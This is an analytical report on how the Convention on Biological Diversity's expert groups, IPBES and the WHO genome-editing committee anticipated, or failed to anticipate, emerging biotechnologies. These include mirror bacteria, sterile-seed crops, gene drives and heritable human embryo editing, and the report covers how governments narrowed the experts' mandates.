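Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought building one was probably at least a decade away, and argued that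 nobody should try.

The convention's experts had not flagged mirror life, which is neither among the trends and applications that the 2019 group listed nor on the full list of 57 from the 2023–24 scan. The closest entries in 2024 were "Advances in xenobiology", meaning work on life with an unnatural chemistry, and an item on protocells and minimal cells. Mirror life could fit under either, but a government would not be alerted to it by reading those headings, and neither item was among the 17 priorities.

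The experts missed the danger of mirror-image organisms, though understandably. Chemists had been making mirror-image proteins for years, so a warning was possible. But few scientists had discussed the danger publicly before December 2024, and the convention's experts included many biosafety officials, lawyers and campaigners, who were unlikely to have come across it. More worryingly, the 12 priorities that the group had no time to assess included the dual use of synthetic biology, meaning its potential for both peaceful and harmful purposes, and the ability to recreate viruses from synthetic DNA. The 2019 group had already pointed out that researchers had rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus this way.

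The 2026 group met seventeen months after the scientists' warning. Its report mentions mirror life once, in a table of potential benefits. Under the target for reducing pollution, the table gives the example of "bacteria with enzymes engineered to degrade ocean plastic and mirror life". This probably means that engineered bacteria could break down mirror organisms as well as plastic, in which case the group listed a defence against mirror life without mentioning the danger. It could also mean that mirror life could itself degrade pollutants, in which case the group listed the danger as a benefit.

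The wording may simply be careless. The experts said the table was not an assessment, and they adopted the report on the last evening of the meeting, which ended at 9.45 p.m. One of their five priorities was artificial cells and synthetic genomics, where mirror life would naturally belong, but they never got to it.

### Sterile seeds

An older case raises the question of whether a warning can prevent what it warns about. In March 1998 the seed company Delta and Pine Land and the US Department of Agriculture received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seed. The company would treat its seed with a chemical before sale to activate a sequence of inserted genes. The farmer's crop would grow normally, but its seeds would not sprout, so the farmer would have to buy new seed every year. Opponents called it "terminator" technology.

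In May 2000 the convention's Conference of the Parties (COP) recommended that governments approve no field tests of crops engineered to produce sterile seed until scientists had enough data to justify the tests. This was a precaution rather than a forecast. No company has ever sold seed of this kind, though the COP's recommendation may not be the reason.

The COP's recommendation probably wasn't what kept sterile seeds off the market. Monsanto, which had been trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, publicly promised not to sell them in October 1999, seven months before the COP acted. Protests by farmers and campaigners had already made the technology a liability. The best available comparison is the United States, where nobody sold the seeds either, even though the country never joined the convention and so had no reason to follow the recommendation.

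The comparison is not conclusive, because seed companies sell worldwide. Brazil, one of the largest markets, later banned the technology by law, and a company that expected such bans would have had less reason to finish developing it, even for American farmers. The recommendation may have helped to keep the technology off the market after the protests faded, but it probably was not what first stopped it. It came two years after the patent, too late to count as early warning.

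### The five groups side by side

| Group | Clearest early call | Lead time | Gaps | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Unfair use of sequence data | 7 years to the decision on sharing benefits | No dates that anyone could check | Created the Cali Fund |
| 2017 | Gene drives need their own risk guidance | 7 years to the guidance | No dates for release | Wrote voluntary guidance for mosquitoes |
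| 2019 | AI for redesigning organisms | 6 years to the first AI-written viral genomes | Mirror life | Adopted its plan for regular scans in 2022 |
| 2024 | Generative AI for microbes and genetic elements | 19 months to the same genomes | Mirror life; 12 of 17 priorities not assessed | Noted the work and did not renew the scan |
| 2026 | None that can be judged yet | Too early | Mirror life only as a benefit; 4 of 5 priorities not discussed | Too early to say |

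None of the groups gave probabilities, so their calibration can't be tested. They usually wrote that something "could" or "might" happen, a claim that no outcome can prove wrong. The 2024 group wrote, for example, that outdoor trials of one engineered fruit fly "might be seen as soon as 2024", which would be true whether the trials took place in 2024, in 2034 or never.

It is also why the record contains so few false alarms. The 2019 group came closest to a list that someone could score. It named 17 applications and gave a stage of development for nearly all of them, from early laboratory work to products on the market, so an assessor could later see which had advanced. In 2024 the group recommended that future scans check the progress of earlier priorities, but the 2026 group started from a new list of 12 areas.

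Comparing the two lists by hand gives an idea of what such a review would find. The priorities that the 2024 group had no time to assess included cleaning up pollution with engineered microbes, altering communities of microbes, and using synthetic biology to help threatened species. All three were priorities again in 2026, and the experts again ran out of time to assess them.

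## Control of the mandate: how governments narrowed the work on synthetic biology

The biodiversity convention's experts ran out of time in 2024 and again in 2026, both times while working under instructions that governments had written. Governments that dislike the direction of a panel's work can decide which subjects it examines, how long it has, and whether it meets again, all without changing anything it has written. This control of the mandate is harder to spot than line-by-line approval because it leaves no altered text to compare with the original.

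The CBD is especially exposed to this kind of control because the COP writes the terms of reference for each expert group, and the group's work ends once it has reported. The COP in practice decides by consensus, so a government that wants the work to stop only has to withhold its agreement to the next group.

### A subject that governments never defined

Campaigners first asked the Convention on Biological Diversity to regulate synthetic biology around 2010, according to a statement by the campaign organisation ETC Group that GMWatch republished. In 2012 the convention's Conference of the Parties (COP) urged governments to take a precautionary approach. The COP reaffirmed that appeal in its October 2014 decision, *New and emerging issues*, and also set up the first expert group. ETC Group (2014) reported that the experts had to define synthetic biology and judge whether existing rules were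 adequate.

The group produced its definition in 2015. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's decision XIII/17, from December 2016, governments called it a useful starting point for technical discussion, and they have not gone further since. Ten years later, their draft decision for Yerevan still cited it in a footnote as the "operational" definition.

The definition of synthetic biology matters because it limits what the experts may study. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty under the convention that took effect in 2003, already covers the safe handling of "living modified organisms", such as engineered crops. Under a broad definition, the experts would study much of what the protocol already covers. Both sides could cite the 2016 decision. In it, governments noted the experts' conclusion that organisms made with current synthetic biology were similar to those the protocol covers. They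 also noted that the protocol's risk assessment methods were a good basis but might need updating.

A second dispute concerned whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue", the convention's official category for subjects that deserve a place on its agenda. In 2008 the COP had adopted seven criteria for this:

- relevance to the convention's aims
- new evidence of unexpected and significant impacts on biodiversity
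- urgency
- geographic spread
- a lack of tools to limit the harm
- the size of the effects on human well-being
- the size of the effects on the economy

These criteria suit an invasive species better than a technology still in the laboratory. An unreleased organism has no geographic spread, and there can be no evidence of its impact on biodiversity. A government that applied the criteria strictly could reject almost any early warning as premature.

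The 2014 decision was headed "New and emerging issues", but governments had not settled whether synthetic biology was one, and in 2022 they stopped trying. Expert groups still met in 2015, 2017 and 2019, so the dispute probably did only modest practical harm. But opponents of the work could always argue that the convention had never properly taken it on.

### From scanning to training

The 2022 COP set up a process for "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment", but governments had agreed to only one round. When the results reached SBSTTA in May 2024, delegates could not agree on what should come next and sent a heavily bracketed draft to the COP in Cali.

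The COP settled the matter on 1 November 2024. In *COP16*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) called the decision "disappointingly hollow". They reported that governments had "not explicitly continued" the scanning process, though they had kept some assessment at a reduced scale after what the pair described as concerted efforts to end it altogether. Both wanted the scan to continue, but the text of the decision supports their account of what happened to it.

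Governments replaced the scan with two things. One was a new expert group, which met in May 2026. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the group's tasks included identifying the current and potential benefits of synthetic biology and the positive and negative impacts of the most recent developments. The group had to find out what those developments were, so in practice it did some scanning. But it met only once, for four days, whereas the previous group had met twice.

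The other was a "thematic action plan" to help poorer countries with training, laboratories and access to technology. This did respond to the experts, since unequal participation by developing countries was one of the five subjects the 2024 group had assessed. That subject was also the easiest of the five for governments to take up, because a voluntary training plan restricts nobody's product. The other four concerned particular technologies, and action on them could have led to restrictions.

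Six weeks after the Cali meeting, 38 scientists published their warning about mirror life in *Science*. The convention then had no regular scan to pick it up. Whatever the weaknesses of the first scan, the members of a new round could hardly have missed the warning.

Governments had treated digital sequence information very differently. They took it out of the synthetic biology programme and gave it a substantial programme of its own, as *International synthetic biology policy developments and implications for global biodiversity goals* recounts. Many of them stood to gain, because the outcome promised payments to countries rich in species. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes the resulting fund as "nearly empty" two years after its creation.

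### The draft that went to Yerevan

By 2026 the argument was about whether the experts should meet again. According to Third World Network, the secretariat's paper for SBSTTA proposed a new group to assess all five priorities that the May meeting had chosen. SBSTTA's recommendation, which the Convention on Biological Diversity issued on 1 August, offered the COP much less.

| Matter | Wording that SBSTTA sent to the COP |
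|---|---|
| A new expert group | Paragraph 8 creates one, and an alternative paragraph declares it unnecessary for now |
| Its subjects | Some combination of AI, conservation uses and methods of assessment, all in brackets |
| Horizon scanning | Mentioned five times, each time in brackets |
| Precaution | Governments are either "reminded" or "urged" to take a precautionary approach, all in brackets |
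| A review of the work done since 2010 | Agreed |

Only three of the fourteen numbered paragraphs in the main text were free of brackets. In two of them, governments took note of the 2026 group's work, adding that its examples of benefits were illustrative and did not come from an assessment. In the third, they asked the secretariat to review everything the convention had done on synthetic biology since 2010, to look for gaps, overlaps and duplication with existing processes under the convention and its protocols, and to map the responsibilities of other international organisations working on the subject. The review would go to SBSTTA before the nineteenth COP, expected around 2030. The secretariat nevertheless announced, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties recognise the world is not on track to achieve biodiversity targets* (2026), that governments had found "widespread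 consensus" on subjects including synthetic biology. That was accurate for the training plan's general aims, but not for the rest.

The bracketed terms of reference for the new group show how precisely governments can control a mandate. One passage lists the subjects the experts might assess and includes a "placeholder for one subject only", so some delegates evidently wanted to leave room for a single topic. None of the options for the group's subjects includes artificial cells and synthetic genomics, the 2026 priority that would cover mirror life. Another bracketed passage would raise the membership to four experts per region, and another would guarantee at least one meeting in person.

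The COP adopted a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan, but the closing press release from the Convention on Biological Diversity does not mention scanning or a new group. Carbon Brief reports that governments signed off all the major texts, but its long account of the outcomes has no section on this decision. The draft that delegates brought to Yerevan would not have restarted the scan, even on the most generous reading. On that reading, it would have created a group to study AI, conservation uses and methods of assessment, and asked the group to review the 2023–24 scanning method "with a view to its continued application". On the least generous reading, it would have left the convention with no expert group on synthetic biology.

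### Was the scan worth keeping?

The best-developed case against the convention's approach is in the 2025 review cited above, written by staff of BASF, which sells engineered crop seed and so has a direct interest in how governments regulate it. They point out that the convention's drafters saw biotechnology as essential to its aims, and that Article 19 promises developing countries a share in the research and its results. They argue that the work that followed dealt almost entirely with precaution, partly because of campaigning against biotechnology, and they welcome COP16's turn to training as a correction. They also argue that products have reached the market safely under existing rules, and that the synthetic biology programme risks duplicating work under the Cartagena Protocol.

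The point about neglected benefits is reasonable, and several reviewers of the 2024 scan made it too. The safety record is less persuasive. It comes mostly from crops, which farmers plant in fields and can stop planting, so it is weak evidence about the safety of a gene drive or a self-spreading vaccine. Governments acknowledged this when they commissioned extra guidance on mosquitoes with gene drives.

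That guidance does support the complaint about duplication, since governments produced it under the protocol and not through the synthetic biology programme. The protocol's members can also propose new topics for guidance before each of their meetings, but this depends on a government having already noticed the problem. The protocol covers only living modified organisms, which leaves out sequence data and AI design tools. Several countries with large biotechnology sectors, including Argentina, Australia and Canada, belong to the convention but have never joined the protocol.

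The main case for scanning comes from campaign groups. Third World Network's *Horizon scanning, monitoring and assessment* (2024), a briefing for delegates to COP16, argued that any training plan should teach developing countries to scan for and assess new technologies themselves. The group's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) again asked governments to concentrate the plan on assessment and regulation. The group had partial success. Delegates accepted better assessment as part of the draft plan's first aim, but put brackets around "monitoring, governance and regulatory" oversight. The draft also includes national horizon scanning as a voluntary step, in brackets. IPS News reported that delegates broadly agreed on training and cooperation, while questions about oversight stayed open.

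Some legal scholars see the same trend across the whole convention. They consider international rules strong when they bind governments, are precise, and give some authority to an independent body, and they argue that the convention's recent decisions on biotechnology have weakened on all three counts. They attribute this to alliances between governments shifting along with the economics of the industry. Their argument fits the scanning process well, since letting it lapse removed authority from experts, and it also fits the loose rules on payments for sequence data.

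Those who call the scan loose are largely right, but its method could be tightened. If looseness had been the only objection, a review of the method should have been the easiest part of the 2026 draft to agree on. Instead, the review was in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and so was a sentence noting that the convention lacked a clear way of identifying new developments. This suggests that some governments did not want a better scan either. The evidence is limited because brackets do not record which delegation asked for them or why, and one government worried about the cost would have been enough to put the text in brackets.

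### Who was speaking

Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in it. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists the nine organisations that commented on the 2024 scan. Five, including ETC Group and the French bee-protection group Pollinis, campaign against uses of genetic engineering or for tighter control of it. The other four, including the Global Industry Coalition, represent companies or researchers who work with it. Campaigners have also sat on the expert groups. One from Third World Network was a member by 2016, according to GMWatch.

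Gene-drive developers have been active too. In December 2017, days before an expert group met, campaigners published emails showing that a public relations firm, Emerging Ag, had used Gates Foundation money to coordinate scientists' contributions to the convention's online forum on synthetic biology. The foundation also funds Target Malaria, which is developing gene-drive mosquitoes. The forum was open to anyone, and campaign groups organise their own side, but governments reading the contributions could not easily have known that one funder had paid to coordinate many of them.

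In November 2018 the COP adopted a conflict-of-interest procedure that requires people nominated to its expert groups to declare their interests. The draft for Yerevan would apply it to any new group. Disclosure helps most with money and employment, and less with a member whose organisation has campaigned on the question for fifteen years, because that member's views are already known.

Governments' control of the mandate also makes the experts' own record harder to judge. The 2026 group did not discuss the danger of mirror life, but governments had given it a single meeting, which left time for only one of its five priorities. Its members chose AI, so they share responsibility for the omission with those governments.

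## Choice of scope: how IPBES has treated new technologies

Under the biodiversity convention, governments narrowed work on synthetic biology that experts had already begun. At IPBES, which assesses the state of nature, governments can exert control earlier, because a subject must be on the programme before anyone writes about it. A scope decision, made before the authors start work, determines which questions a panel will assess and which it will leave out, usually without anyone having to explain the omissions.

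New technologies barely appear in the subjects that governments and others proposed to IPBES in 2013 and 2023, or in the outline of its next global assessment. Critics could take this as evidence that IPBES missed synthetic biology and AI, though its defenders could reply that nobody had asked it to examine them.

### How a subject gets onto the programme

CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes the IPBES programme up to 2030 as "entirely demand-driven". Governments and biodiversity treaties can send formal requests. UN agencies, scientific organisations, campaign groups, indigenous peoples and companies can send only "inputs and suggestions", under IPBES's *Procedure for receiving and prioritizing requests put to the Platform* (2013). A subject then passes through several stages:

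1. The sender submits it at least six months before a plenary, with information on its urgency, its scale and the likely cost.
2. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau, the small group that oversees IPBES's administration, rank the submissions. They also prepare an initial scoping of promising subjects, which covers feasibility and cost.
3. The plenary of governments decides which subjects to take further.
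4. Experts chosen by the panel draft a full scoping report, which lists the chapters and what each will cover.
5. The plenary approves that report, and the panel then selects the authors.

The senders must also describe how imminent the risk is, how much scientific literature exists, and why IPBES is better placed than others to do the work. These are sensible questions for a body that reviews published research, but a technology still in the laboratory will do badly on the first two. The biodiversity convention's criteria for "new and emerging issues" created much the same problem.

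The last question counts against a subject that another body already covers. In 2013 the panel and the Bureau called the oceans a "very important topic" but advised against a separate assessment because the UN was already preparing one. Synthetic biology had been on the biodiversity convention's agenda for several years by then, so anyone proposing it to IPBES would have had to explain why the convention's work was not enough.

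Pollination is an example of the kind of subject that does well at IPBES. New Zealand proposed it as an early demonstration of what IPBES could do, partly because researchers had already published a lot about it. The panel and the Bureau agreed that it could be a "flagship", and IPBES published the assessment in 2016.

### What governments and others asked for

IPBES's *Supporting documentation on the prioritization of requests, inputs and suggestions* (2013) lists everything IPBES had received by 21 May 2013. Its 79 entries came from ten governments, four conventions and ten other organisations. None of these bodies asked for an assessment of synthetic biology or AI. The closest is a line in the CBD's submission requesting training for countries in managing living modified organisms, such as engineered crops.

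Four of the assessments that IPBES later published grew out of subjects on this list.

| Assessment | Among those who proposed the subject | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pollination (2016) | New Zealand, Norway, the CBD | Trends in pollinators and the effects on food and ecosystems |
| Scenarios and models (2016) | France, Mexico, the International Council for Science | Which methods could project changes in nature |
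| Global assessment (2019) | Japan, Norway, the UK, the CBD | The state of nature and progress towards the 2020 targets |
| Invasive species (2023) | France, Mexico, a Japanese research institute | Effects of invasive species, and how to monitor and control them |

When technology did come up in 2013, it was mostly as a way of measuring nature. Mexico wanted satellites to track the loss of habitats, and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted a data centre. The usual reply was that IPBES could assess such tools and help people find them but had no mandate to build them or run monitoring programmes. A proposal to freeze samples of the world's species in a thousand large tanks of liquid nitrogen also fell outside the mandate.

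Some governments still see digital technology mainly as a tool for monitoring nature. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in July 2026, during a discussion of how to measure progress towards the CBD's targets, Kenya asked for specialists in AI and geospatial technology on a technical group under the convention. The request did not concern AI's possible effects on nature.

Pesticides fared better than biotechnology because pollution was an established subject. France and Mexico raised it in 2013, and the panel and the Bureau recommended covering it in the regional and global assessments, but it did not get its own assessment. Ten years later the French Foundation for Research on Biodiversity described pollution as the missing assessment, since IPBES had ranked pollution among the main causes of biodiversity loss. The foundation also proposed comparing pesticide use, fertiliser use and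 biodiversity since 1900.

### Too late to be a warning

The dates of these assessments limit what they could have anticipated. Farmers had been using genetically modified crops and neonicotinoids, a class of insecticide that can harm bees, since the 1990s. In 2013, the year New Zealand made its request, the EU restricted the use of three neonicotinoids on crops that attract bees. The 2016 assessment could help governments weigh the evidence on both technologies, but it came too late to be an early warning about either.

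Gene drives in rodents fall well within the scope of the 2023 invasive species assessment. But the CBD's experts had called gene drives urgent in 2017, so IPBES could at most have added detail to a warning governments already had.

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known, governments approved the outlines of the two December 2024 assessments, one on the links between biodiversity, water, food and health and the other on transformative change. The plenary approved the work "as outlined" in the two scoping reports. It also invited the leaders of the first assessment to consider having fewer chapters, provided the content of each stayed the same. Authors can discuss a new technology where it is relevant to their chapter, but they cannot easily give it a chapter of its own.

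### A horizon scan that was "not a mandated activity"

IPBES did receive one proposal to look ahead, a horizon scan that UNEP suggested in 2013. It would be a quick exercise to bring IPBES up to date with what similar scans had found, and would cover current and emerging issues likely to affect biodiversity in the short to medium term. The proposal did not single out technology, but such a scan would naturally include it.

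The panel and the Bureau replied that this was "not a mandated activity", though it would be "very valuable" for IPBES to be alert to issues its members might want it to address. They considered it "not a high priority for urgent action" and suggested that the plenary could ask them to review other organisations' scans from time to time. Their examples of emerging issues were the loss of pollinators, ocean acidification and one technology, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate).

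The proposal came from a UN agency, so the rules classed it as a suggestion rather than a request. This may have mattered little, since the panel and the Bureau ranked both kinds together and several suggestions from bodies other than governments reached the programme. The more likely obstacle was that the 2013 plenary was about to launch IPBES's first assessments, and a scan would have competed with them for staff and money.

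The CBD's governments went further in 2018, when they agreed on a need for regular horizon scanning of synthetic biology. They did not hand the task to IPBES. In December 2022, at the meeting in Montreal that set up the convention's own scan, they also put forward subjects for IPBES. Submissions to IPBES from the EU and Bolivia describe four of these:

- spatial planning and the connections between habitats
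- monitoring of biodiversity
- pollution
- living well in harmony with Mother Earth, a concept that Bolivia has long promoted

None of the IPBES assessments is about technology. Governments seem to have kept emerging biotechnology for the Convention on Biological Diversity, where they could negotiate the consequences themselves, and left the general state of nature to IPBES. That division is reasonable, provided governments do address emerging biotechnology under the convention.

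### The next round of proposals

IPBES invited further proposals for its programme by 1 January 2023. A list of 30 submissions on the IPBES website, apparently from that round, includes 15 from national governments. For example, the United States wanted work on marine fisheries and restoration, and the UK proposed an assessment of gender and biodiversity. The short descriptions in the list do not mention synthetic biology, gene drives or AI.

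The list omits at least two suggestions for the same plenary, one on human rights and one on gaps in ocean research, which Morgera and Shannon describe in *Suggesting new areas of work for IPBES*. IPBES also took proposals for the programme that began in 2019, and ONet's *What should IPBES work on?* advertised a further call that closed in May 2025. The lists from 2013 and 2023 therefore support the claim that nobody asked for an assessment of these technologies, but they do not prove it for every round.

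### The outline of the second global assessment

The panel and the Bureau wrote the first sketch of the outline for the second global assessment, IPBES's *Initial scoping report for a second global assessment* (2023), which does not name any technology. They then planned a workshop of about 60 experts to develop it. The final version, IPBES's *Scoping report for a second global assessment of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2025), gives each chapter an indicative length. Governments approved the outline in December 2024, and IPBES plans to publish the assessment at the end of 2028.

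| Chapter | Indicative length (words) | Mentions of technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Setting the scene | 15,000 | None |
| 2. Knowledge systems and Indigenous Peoples | 20,000 | The technologies that Indigenous communities use to govern their land and waters |
| 3. Status and trends | 60,000 | "Technological change", in a list of indirect causes of biodiversity loss |
| 4. Future pathways | 25,000 | None |
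| 5. Options for action | 25,000 | None |

The third chapter has four main parts, one of which covers both direct and indirect causes of change. If the parts are of equal length, this one will have at most 15,000 words. If half of those go to indirect causes, split equally among the five that the outline names, technological change will get about 1,500 words, roughly 1% of the report, for everything from fishing gear to AI. The outline doesn't require equal shares, but it gives no reason to favour technology.

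Other parts of the outline are less relevant to new technologies than they sound. Authors are meant to address "emerging issues", but the outline's examples are mostly gaps in the first assessment, such as the oceans and neglected groups of species. They are also meant to explore "potential surprises", which here means surprises in ecosystems.

The assessment could still cover new technologies indirectly. It has to help governments judge progress towards the targets they adopted in Montreal in 2022, and Target 17 is about biosafety and sharing the benefits of biotechnology. An author could justify writing about gene drives on that basis. But the target concerns what governments have done to manage biotechnology, so it does not require authors to say which products are coming or when.

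The fourth chapter covers the period up to 2100, with a focus on 2030 to 2050, and would be the natural place for projections about technology. It will draw on several kinds of scenario, including target-seeking ones, which start from a goal and work back to what would achieve it. The climate scenarios that relied on carbon capture were of this kind. If the authors use such scenarios without examining the technologies in them, they could repeat the IPCC's problem with built-in assumptions, even though the outline never mentions a particular technology.

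The timetable is another constraint. Authors cannot normally cite new research once the second external review begins, in the second quarter of 2027, unless a reviewer's comment prompts it. The plenary will consider the report in the last quarter of 2028, so its newest evidence will usually be about eighteen months old on publication, which is a serious problem for AI though a minor one for forests.

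### Is "nobody asked" a good defence?

The defence is partly right. IPBES works on what governments choose, and neither the 2013 nor the 2023 list includes a request for an assessment of synthetic biology or AI. IPBES also had good reason to concentrate on other subjects, because the main direct causes of biodiversity loss are changes in the use of land and sea, overexploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Nobody has released a gene-drive organism into the wild, so there was no damage from them to assess.

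But the defence does not cover looking ahead in general, because UNEP proposed that in 2013. Scientists also bear some of the responsibility. The expert panel helped to rank the proposals and to write the 2023 sketch of the global assessment. Its members could have suggested a section on emerging technologies, which governments could then have accepted or refused. The published sketch contains no such suggestion, though some members may have raised the idea and lost the argument.

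IPBES never set out to search for new developments, so the charge that it "missed" these technologies is also hard to sustain. Requests and outlines are not enough to judge how well a chapter covered a technology, such as gene drives in the assessment of invasive species or digital tools in the 2026 assessment of business and biodiversity. The record of scope decisions is therefore too limited to rate IPBES's foresight. The fairer criticism is that its procedure favours subjects with a large literature and an established constituency, so an early warning about a technology would have to come from elsewhere.

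For several years the biodiversity convention covered new technologies, but its governments did not renew their horizon scan in 2024, which weakens the case for leaving the subject out of IPBES's work. In 2013 the panel suggested periodically reviewing other organisations' scans. That would be a cheap way to fill some of the gap and would not need a new assessment.

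## Advice after the event: the WHO committee on genome editing

IPBES was never asked to assess emerging technologies. The WHO did take one on, human genome editing, but it appointed its committee only after a scientist had edited embryos that became children, which other bodies had been warning about for three years. Because the committee could not have warned of the event that led to its creation, it is fairer to ask whether it looked ahead any better afterwards and whether anyone followed its advice.

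### Three years of warnings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Chinese researchers report the first use of CRISPR on human embryos, choosing embryos that could not develop into babies |
| October 2015 | The bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, calls for a moratorium on heritable editing |
| December 2015 | An international summit in Washington calls heritable editing in patients irresponsible until researchers settle the safety questions and there is broad agreement in society |
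| February 2017 | The US National Academies conclude that trials might one day be acceptable, under strict conditions |
| November 2018 | He Jiankui announces the birth of gene-edited twins |
| December 2018 | The WHO sets up its committee |
| July 2021 | The committee publishes its reports |

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had tried to disable the CCR5 gene, which HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos whose father carried the virus. Doctors already had safer ways to stop a father passing on HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

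UNESCO had warned against the act itself just over three years earlier, though it did not predict who would do it or when. The message also reached China. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a host of the 2015 summit, alongside the US academies and Britain's Royal Society.

So the failure was mostly that people did not act on what they already knew. According to *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, a review of the ethical literature, Chinese guidelines already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction. *Governing with public engagement* reports that dozens of people, including academic collaborators and a Nobel laureate, knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. At the Hong Kong summit where He presented his work, the biologist David Baltimore said that "we had no authority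 to stop him".

The WHO could have convened its committee up to three years earlier. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration, the country's drug regulator, from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The scientific academies had also left some room for interpretation. The 2017 report treated heritable editing as something that might become acceptable, and the organisers of the Hong Kong summit went further days after He's announcement. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that they judged the risks too great for trials but thought it was time to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway toward such trials". An ambitious scientist could take this to mean that the disagreement was about when to begin trials.

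### What the committee produced

The WHO's committee dealt with rules and institutions and gave no dates for the technology. A separate commission, convened by the US academies and the Royal Society, considered when heritable editing would be safe enough to use and reported in 2020.

The committee soon reached its first conclusion, with its co-chair, Margaret Hamburg, saying in March 2019 that it was irresponsible for anyone to proceed with heritable editing in patients at that time, according to Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019). The committee stopped short of a moratorium, which several leading scientists, including the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier, had called for in *Nature* that month. In July the WHO's Director-General asked regulators everywhere not to approve such work.

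The committee later wrote that governments had heeded this call. It gave the example of Russia, where the health ministry said it would not approve a researcher's plan to edit embryos. But according to the WHO, the ministry also cited restrictions in its existing policies, so it might have refused anyway.

The second product was a registry of clinical trials, which the WHO launched in August 2019. It lists the genome-editing trials found in data that national registries already send to the WHO. Hamburg hoped that journals and funders would enforce registration by refusing to publish or pay for unregistered work.

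The He Jiankui case shows that such a registry can help expose an experiment but may not prevent it. He entered his study in China's trial registry in November 2018, long after the pregnancy began, and a reporter from *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and broke the story. The committee noted that publicity would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021). It also knew that some stem-cell clinics had registered worthless procedures as trials to make them look legitimate.

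The recommendations of July 2021 cover nine areas:

- leadership by the WHO and its Director-General
- international collaboration on oversight
- registries
- research and medical treatment abroad
- illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research
- patents
- public education and engagement
- ethical principles for the WHO's own work
- a review of the recommendations

The fifth is the most direct response to the He case, in which the people He confided in had no obvious place to take their doubts. The committee wanted a confidential channel through which anyone could report a suspicious experiment to the WHO, which would pass the report to whichever regulator, ministry, journal or funder was best placed to investigate. The system would also protect the person who made the report. The committee admitted, however, that there was little enthusiasm for new mechanisms, partly because of money.

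The committee considered a permanent international body and looked at the IPCC, UNESCO's ethics work and an OECD working party as models. All of them cost considerably more than anyone was spending on the governance of genome editing, so the committee recommended only an "ongoing international process".

The separate governance framework gives regulators long lists of questions and tools, from criminal law to conditions on research grants. A commentary published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, praised much of the work but described the framework as "a delicatessen of useful heuristics". That seems right, because the framework would give a ministry with no rules many options but little advice on which to choose first.

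### The invented cases as forecasts

The committee assigned no probabilities to the framework's seven invented cases, and warned that some were speculative while others had already happened. The fifth, in which a maverick researcher announces plans for heritable editing at an international meeting, is clearly based on He Jiankui. Two other cases contain expectations that can now be checked against what happened.

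In the first case, a team from a rich country wants to test a genome-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease in West Africa, where the disease is most common. According to the WHO text, a successful treatment would probably be affordable mainly in rich countries, and only to the wealthiest people where the trial took place.

Britain approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy, in November 2023, and the United States followed in December. It treats sickle-cell disease and has an American list price of $2.2 million per patient. Doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them, destroy the remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells. A country therefore needs specialist transplant hospitals as well as money to offer the treatment. Early approvals came from rich countries, including Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, while about three-quarters of babies with the disease are born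 in sub-Saharan Africa.

The committee correctly anticipated the problem of access to genome-editing therapies 28 months before the first one was approved. This was not difficult to foresee, because sickle-cell patients had been receiving edited cells in trials since 2019, and in the same year a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease had gone on sale for about $2.1 million.

The committee was less accurate about where the research would happen. Casgevy's makers ran their main trials in North America and Europe, so West Africans did not bear the risks of a treatment they could not afford. The committee had mentioned this alternative, in which the treatment would reach poorer countries once someone had made it affordable there, but that second step has not yet happened.

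In the sixth case, a fertility clinic deliberately sets up in a country with minimal rules, offers heritable editing and advertises to customers abroad.

In November 2025, *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo. It also reported that the company had been looking for places that allow embryo editing, and that its executives had privately spoken of an interested couple with a genetic disease. The University of Southern California's *Build-A-Baby* lists the United Arab Emirates among those places. Fortune (2025) puts the company's funding at $30 million. According to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*, Preventive denies the main claim and says it does only preclinical research.

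A second company, led by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, also wants to correct inherited mutations in embryos. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, calls it Origin Genomics and describes it testing its method on cells in New York.

The committee was right that commercial firms would be drawn to this work and that at least one would look abroad for weaker rules, but it pictured the wrong kind of firm. The clinic it described belongs to "unscrupulous entrepreneurs" who evade the law and sell directly to patients, whereas Preventive and Origin are venture-backed companies in a country with strict rules, and both say they are doing the safety research first. Accrediting clinics, one of the tools the committee suggested for this case, would have little effect on a company that treats no patients yet. Hamburg's plan to enforce registration through funders and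 journals is also weak here, because a company with private investors needs no research grant and may not need to publish.

Patents might work better. The committee heard that the Broad Institute, which holds important CRISPR patents, does not license them for heritable editing in patients. A company that hopes to attract investors probably cares more about clear patent rights than a rogue clinic does. But the committee pointed out that patents apply only in the countries that grant them, so moving abroad could avoid this obstacle too.

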